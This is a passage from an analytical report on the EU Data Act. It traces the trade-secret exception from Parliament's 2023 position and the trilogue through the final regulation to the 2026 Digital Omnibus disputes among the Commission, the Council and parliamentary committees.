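Breton's objection is sound for some emergencies. In an epidemic, a mobile operator could still supply anonymous counts of how many phones moved between two districts. But the authorities might need coded records of individual phones to find out whether the same phones went on to a third district, and EU law treats such records as personal data. A public body could cite the rule on pseudonymisation that remains in Article 18(5), but its case would be weak because three other articles limit requests to non-personal data.

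Other members thought governments would get too much data. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Socialist, said companies would have to share more with them than she would have liked. Cristian Terheş of the ECR went further and claimed that public bodies could access people's data directly. His claim does not match the committee report, under which a public body would have to send a written, justified request through the coordinator, and the company could decline it on specified grounds.

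### Reactions outside Parliament

Although the law was meant to open up manufacturers' data, SMEunited's *EU Data Act* (2023), a statement by the European association of small and medium-sized businesses on the day of the committee vote, called the result a "missed opportunity". Its secretary general, Véronique Willems, complained of unjustified restrictions on access for small maintenance and repair firms. These firms would pay only the direct cost of the data, so price was not their main problem. Her complaint better fits the exclusion of derived data, since a workshop may need the fault code that a manufacturer calls the product of a complex algorithm.

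The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), by contrast, welcomed the plenary vote on 20 March. European Rubber Journal's *ACEA welcomes European Parliament’s adoption of data act* (2023) quotes it calling the act a "thorough and unambiguous law" that would give users control over all the data their vehicle shares, "with no exceptions". That is true only if "shares" excludes the data that the law lets carmakers keep. ACEA's approval suggests that large manufacturers could accept Parliament's scope, which partly supports SMEunited's complaint.

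Technology companies were less satisfied than the carmakers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2023) acknowledged on 14 March that Parliament and the national governments had made helpful changes on trade secrets and on overly broad government requests, but said structural flaws remained. On the same day, AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, called in *Achieving clarity on the EU Data Act* (2023) for effective protection of trade secrets and a clearer definition of "data holder".

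The request for a clearer definition was well founded. Parliament had defined a data holder partly as someone with a contractual right to use the data. A manufacturer that collected readings without such a contract might therefore argue that it was not a data holder and had no duty to share them. That would reward the company for failing to ask the user's permission. The uncertainty could hurt users as much as AmCham EU's members.

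Within Parliament, Renew Europe (2023) welcomed the vote as a victory for users and claimed credit for giving them rights over "all data they generate with their products". That is an overstatement, because Parliament's position excludes derived data.

Parliament met some of the demands that the consumer organisation BEUC had made in October 2022. It kept del Castillo's extension of the dark-pattern ban to data holders and improved the wording. An interface would breach Article 4(1d) if it made it unduly difficult for users to exercise their rights, so consumers would have less need to prove that a company meant to deceive them. But Parliament also kept the exemption for small manufacturers and still excluded much of the processed data that BEUC wanted the law to cover. Open Future, which had called for company data to serve a wide range of public purposes, got less than the Commission had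 offered.

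## The 2023 agreement and the reopening of the law

Parliament's text for the trilogue ruled out any general right to refuse to share data, while the Council wanted to allow refusal in exceptional cases. Parliament's negotiators accepted the exception in June 2023, but only under strict conditions that several governments have spent much of 2026 trying to loosen.

### How the exception entered the talks

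The wording came from the Swedish government, which chaired the Council's talks in the first half of 2023. According to Digital Watch's *Fifth compromise text on EU Data Act*, the Swedish version let a company refuse access if the company could demonstrate that serious economic damage was likely. *EU Data Act: A trade secret exception?*, by the law firm Linklaters, gave a risk of insolvency as an example of such damage. On that reading, few companies could have used the exception.

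German industry wanted a much broader right to refuse to share data. On 4 May 2023 the chief executives of Siemens, SAP, Siemens Healthineers, the software company DATEV and the medical technology firm Brainlab signed *Deep concerns from European industry* (2023), a letter from DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's digital industry. They asked for safeguards that would let companies refuse whenever trade secrets, cybersecurity, health or safety were at risk, with no threshold for how likely or serious the harm had to be. They also wanted government requests limited to clearly defined emergencies and cloud contracts left largely to the parties. They complained of the "break-neck speed" of the negotiations.

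The signatories' most specific worry was that a company might have to disclose data to a competitor in a country outside Europe where the law's safeguards had no effect. This is a stronger point than the general complaint about competitiveness, because a duty to erase misused data is of little use if no court will enforce it. But they gave no example of this happening. Their claim that the law would force companies to share "core know-how and design data" is misleading, because the access rules cover data from the use of a product. A customer could not demand the design files, although some of the usage data might reveal part of what is in them.

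The Swedish wording was older than the letter, and the signatories acknowledged "modest improvements" under the Swedish presidency, so the letter was not the source of the exception. It may have had more effect on the Commission. Three of its four addressees were President Ursula von der Leyen and the commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton. Linklaters, citing press reports from later in the talks, wrote that the Commission was open to the Council's safeguards as long as companies used them only on an "exceptional basis".

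Members of Parliament were more reluctant, arguing, as del Castillo had in 2022, that letting companies refuse on their own authority would undermine the purpose of the law. According to Linklaters, they proposed instead that the two sides sign a contract listing the possible reasons for refusal. This was a concession, because Parliament's position of March 2023 had allowed a data holder only to suspend sharing after a breach. Agence Europe's *'Data Act', EU Council and European Parliament close to agreement* reported that Parliament and the Council were close to agreement on trade secrets by 8 June. They agreed on the law at the trilogue of 27 June.

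Del Castillo led the team that accepted the exception. The agreed text alone does not show whether she resisted it until the end or came to agree with it, so the concession is better evidence of what Parliament would accept than of what she wanted.

### From safeguards to refusal

The final law, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has one procedure for users in Article 4 and a parallel one for third parties in Article 5. Article 4 would apply, for example, if a customer asked the manufacturer of its packaging machine for pressure readings that contain trade secrets.

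1. The manufacturer must identify which of the data are trade secrets, including in the metadata.
2. Before any disclosure, the manufacturer and the customer must agree on proportionate safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict access protocols. If the data are to go to a maintenance firm, the manufacturer agrees the safeguards with that firm, which can receive trade secrets only as far as its task for the customer strictly requires.
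3. If they cannot agree, the manufacturer may withhold the trade-secret data. If they agree but the recipient then fails to apply the safeguards or undermines confidentiality, the manufacturer may suspend sharing. In both cases it must give its reasons in writing and notify the competent national authority, naming the safeguards that are missing.
4. In exceptional circumstances, the manufacturer may refuse a request for specific data even though safeguards are in place. It must show that it is highly likely to suffer serious economic damage despite them. It must support this with objective evidence, such as the poor enforceability of trade-secret protection abroad, the confidentiality of the data or the novelty of the product. Again, it must explain the decision in writing and notify the authority.

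Under recital 31, serious economic damage means serious and irreparable loss. Under the same recital, a data holder cannot, in principle, refuse a request solely because the data are trade secrets, which keeps much of del Castillo's original rule. The final law also keeps her clarification of Article 8(6), so it retains her approach but adds an exception for serious economic damage.

That exception is hard to use because, as the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm pointed out in *Trade secrets and the Digital Omnibus*, a company has to demonstrate the harm before it happens, using data that have not yet left its control. A company that has never documented what its secrets are worth will struggle to do so.

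The power to withhold data in step 3 may matter more in everyday disputes. A manufacturer can withhold the data from the start if the parties disagree about safeguards, without proving any economic damage. The safeguards it demands must be proportionate, but the law still sets no deadline for agreeing on them, so a customer whose machine is idle may accept excessive terms.

A customer or third party that objects can complain to the national authority, which must decide without undue delay whether sharing should start or resume, and on what conditions. They can also agree with the manufacturer to use a dispute settlement body, or go to court at any stage. The manufacturer withholds the data until it loses a ruling or agrees to share, so these remedies depend heavily on how fast the authorities work. Simmons & Simmons reported in *Regulating Data* (2026) that Germany designated its authority,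 the Federal Network Agency, only through a law that took effect on 30 May 2026. By then the Data Act had applied for more than eight months.

The final Article 11 also benefited data holders. Del Castillo had applied the duty to erase misused data only to data recipients, but the final text extends it to users who remove technical protections or fail to maintain the agreed safeguards.

### Del Castillo's draft and the final law

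| Subject | Del Castillo's draft, September 2022 | Final law, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Free for the user; raw data made usable, with metadata; no derived data; micro, small and medium-sized manufacturers generally exempt | Free for the user; readily available raw and pre-processed data, with metadata; no derived data; micro and small manufacturers generally exempt, medium-sized ones only temporarily |
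| Trade secrets | Safeguards before disclosure; a recital rules out refusal | Safeguards before disclosure; power to withhold or suspend; refusal in exceptional circumstances |
| Compensation from third parties | Reasonable, possibly linked to expected profit; small and medium-sized recipients pay only the direct cost | Reasonable, may include a margin and reflect investment in the data; small and medium-sized recipients and non-profit research bodies pay no more than the cost of supply |
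| Government requests | Non-personal data only; free for emergency response, otherwise at least cost plus a reasonable margin; small and medium-sized companies exempt | Pseudonymised personal data possible in emergencies; free for emergency response except from micro and small companies, otherwise cost plus a reasonable margin; micro and small companies exempt outside emergencies |
| Cloud switching | Providers remove "significant" obstacles; no fixed limit for technically difficult switches | Providers remove obstacles, without that qualifier; normal transition of 30 days, at most seven months in difficult cases |

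The two texts are closest on access, but the final law again puts the explicit exclusion of derived data in a recital, which a court may give less weight than an article. It therefore remains open to dispute whether the access rules cover data such as a tractor's fault code.

Del Castillo also recovered a little of her exemption for medium-sized manufacturers, which Parliament had dropped. The access rules exempt products from companies that have been medium-sized for less than a year, and a medium-sized company's new products for their first year on the market. This gives growing manufacturers time to adapt, whereas her draft would have exempted them for as long as they stayed medium-sized.

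The negotiators gave Breton part of what he had asked for in March on government requests for data. In an emergency, a public body can demand pseudonymised personal data if it shows that non-personal data are not enough. For other tasks laid down in law, it can request only non-personal data, as del Castillo had wanted. It must also have exhausted other means of obtaining the data, including offering to buy them at market rates.

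### The vote of November 2023

The European Parliament approved the agreed law on 9 November 2023 by 481 votes to 31, with 71 abstentions. In its press release on the vote, *Parliament backs plans for better access to, and use of, data*, del Castillo called the law a "game-changer". She said that data on how industrial equipment works would help factories, farms and construction companies improve production lines and supply chains. She also expected easy access to "an almost infinite amount of high-quality data".

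That last phrase is stronger than the text she had negotiated, given its limits on unstored and derived data. Del Castillo did not mention the new right to refuse in her statement. In the same press release, Parliament took credit for securing a "clear definition" of trade secrets, but the law refers to the existing definition in the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive.

Table.Media reported that companies were still sceptical on the eve of the vote because they feared for their trade secrets. Their doubts were reasonable, since nobody could yet know what an authority would accept as proof of serious economic damage. Users, in turn, could not know how much proof a manufacturer would have to give them.

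### The Digital Omnibus

The law began to apply on 12 September 2025. Less than ten weeks later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed to amend it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU digital laws. That was too early to learn much from actual refusals to share data. The Commission also published no impact assessment with the package, and many governments complained about this during the Council's talks.

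The Commission also wants to let a data holder refuse to share data if it shows a high risk that trade secrets would reach entities in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection than the EU, and that someone there would unlawfully acquire, use or disclose them. Siemens, SAP and the other signatories had raised this worry in May 2023.

Opinions differ on how much this would change. The secretariat of the Council of the EU wrote in *Guidance for further work*, a note of 1 June 2026 to the member states' ambassadors, that the Commission had not changed Article 4(8) in substance. In *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig expected data holders to gain stronger and more readily available rights to refuse.

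Greenberg Traurig's reading is more convincing. Weak legal protection abroad is now one piece of evidence for serious economic damage, but under the proposal it could support a refusal without proof of that damage. If the packaging-machine customer chose a maintenance firm with a parent company in a country with weak trade-secret law, the dispute would shift from the manufacturer's likely losses to that country's courts and the firm's ownership. The manufacturer would still have to show a high risk, but that is probably easier than showing irreparable loss.

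The Commission also proposed to relax the cloud rules for two groups of contracts concluded on or before 12 September 2025. The first covers services that the provider has mostly adapted to a customer's needs, and the second covers services from small and medium-sized providers and from somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. These providers would not have to renegotiate the contracts before they expire, but they would still have to phase out switching charges. A factory that signed a five-year contract for a tailored platform in August 2025 might therefore wait until 2030 for its full switching rights.

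The Commission would replace most of the "exceptional need" test for government requests with a narrower regime, which Greenberg Traurig described as tied almost exclusively to genuine public emergencies. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for much the same in 2023. The Commission's proposal is more restrictive than del Castillo's 2022 draft, which still allowed paid requests for other legal tasks.

### Governments against the committees

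Trade secrets soon became one of the main disputes over the Omnibus in the Council. Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France were among the governments that wanted stronger protection, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Some governments wanted more grounds for refusal and an end to the automatic notice to the national authority, which they considered too bureaucratic.

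The case against notifying the authority is weak. A data holder already has to gather the evidence, which is most of the work, and send the user its reasons in writing, so the notice adds little. Without it, an authority would hear about a refusal only if someone complained, and a small repair shop might not think complaining is worth the effort.

The Czech government, by contrast, argued that the negotiating text would make the trade-secret exemptions "widely applicable" and so undermine the main principles of the Data Act. Its objection appeared in comments that the Council of the EU collected after a meeting on 15 June 2026. A week later, the Cypriot presidency circulated a draft of the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Simmons & Simmons reported that the draft kept the Commission's new ground for refusal and added a requirement for the Commission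 to issue guidance on proving serious economic damage and on the enforceability of trade-secret protection abroad. The draft also allowed cloud providers to charge proportionate penalties when customers leave fixed-term contracts early.

In APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), a press release of 8 October, Austria rejected the compromise then under discussion because it thought future Commission guidelines would not give companies enough legal certainty. It wanted clear rules for access requests that involve trade secrets, and proportionate duties on cloud switching.

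The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) listed the protection of trade secrets among the position's main elements. The objections Rudl reported were about the missing impact assessment and the rules on cookies, so Germany's vote is not clear evidence of a dispute over the Data Act.

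Two parliamentary committees that advise on the package have drafts that would instead limit refusals to share data. The European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), written by the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, would delete the new ground for refusal and return to the 2023 approach, with safeguards as the normal protection and refusal as a last resort. In the internal market committee, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba drafted stricter conditions for refusal. According to Simmons & Simmons, data holders could not rely on "generalised assumptions" about a country or a company's ownership. They would have to identify a specific risk that proportionate safeguards could not address, and the authority would have to review every refusal quickly. In the packaging-machine case, the manufacturer would need evidence about the maintenance firm itself, beyond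 the nationality of its parent company.

Both drafts would also remove the cloud exemptions. They argue that the exemptions would lock customers in for years and that providers could relabel standard services as custom-made to escape the rules. The cut-off date limits the risk of relabelling, since no new contract could qualify, but a provider could still relabel a service under an old contract. The drafts also cite Article 31 of the present law, which already contains lighter rules for services that really are custom-built.

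The industry and civil liberties committees lead Parliament's work on the package. In their joint draft report of 22 June, Aura Salla of the EPP and the Socialist Marina Kaljurand proposed no changes to the trade-secret clause. Simmons & Simmons took this to mean that the lead committees were content with the Commission's wording. That conclusion may be premature, because the report was a first draft. When members presented it on 13 July, negotiations on amendments were still to come after the summer, as Tar reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (2026). Del Castillo does not appear to have commented publicly on these changes.

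Outside the institutions, industry and digital rights groups both dislike how the package is changing, for opposite reasons. On 3 June, business federations including those of Germany, France, Italy and Poland warned the Council that the Cypriot compromise might dilute the Commission's proposal so much that it brought companies no meaningful relief. They also opposed a quick deal, arguing that time pressure during the Data Act negotiations had left legal questions unresolved. Some business groups want trade secrets taken out of the law altogether, because proving harm case by case is costly and uncertain. Removing them could make the duty to give access meaningless, which del Castillo's draft had tried to prevent.

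EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, opposed the whole Omnibus in April. It argued that the Commission was presenting a "shift in power" as simplification, and that lawmakers should reject the restructuring of the data rules unless it restored or improved existing safeguards, enforcement and people's rights. The new ground for refusal partly supports that complaint, because it would give data holders another way to turn users down. The cut in government requests supports it less, because it would reduce the state's access to company data without changing users' rights.

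In March, EU leaders asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026. Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027, and the trilogue can start after that. The 2023 rules continue to apply until the institutions agree on a new text.
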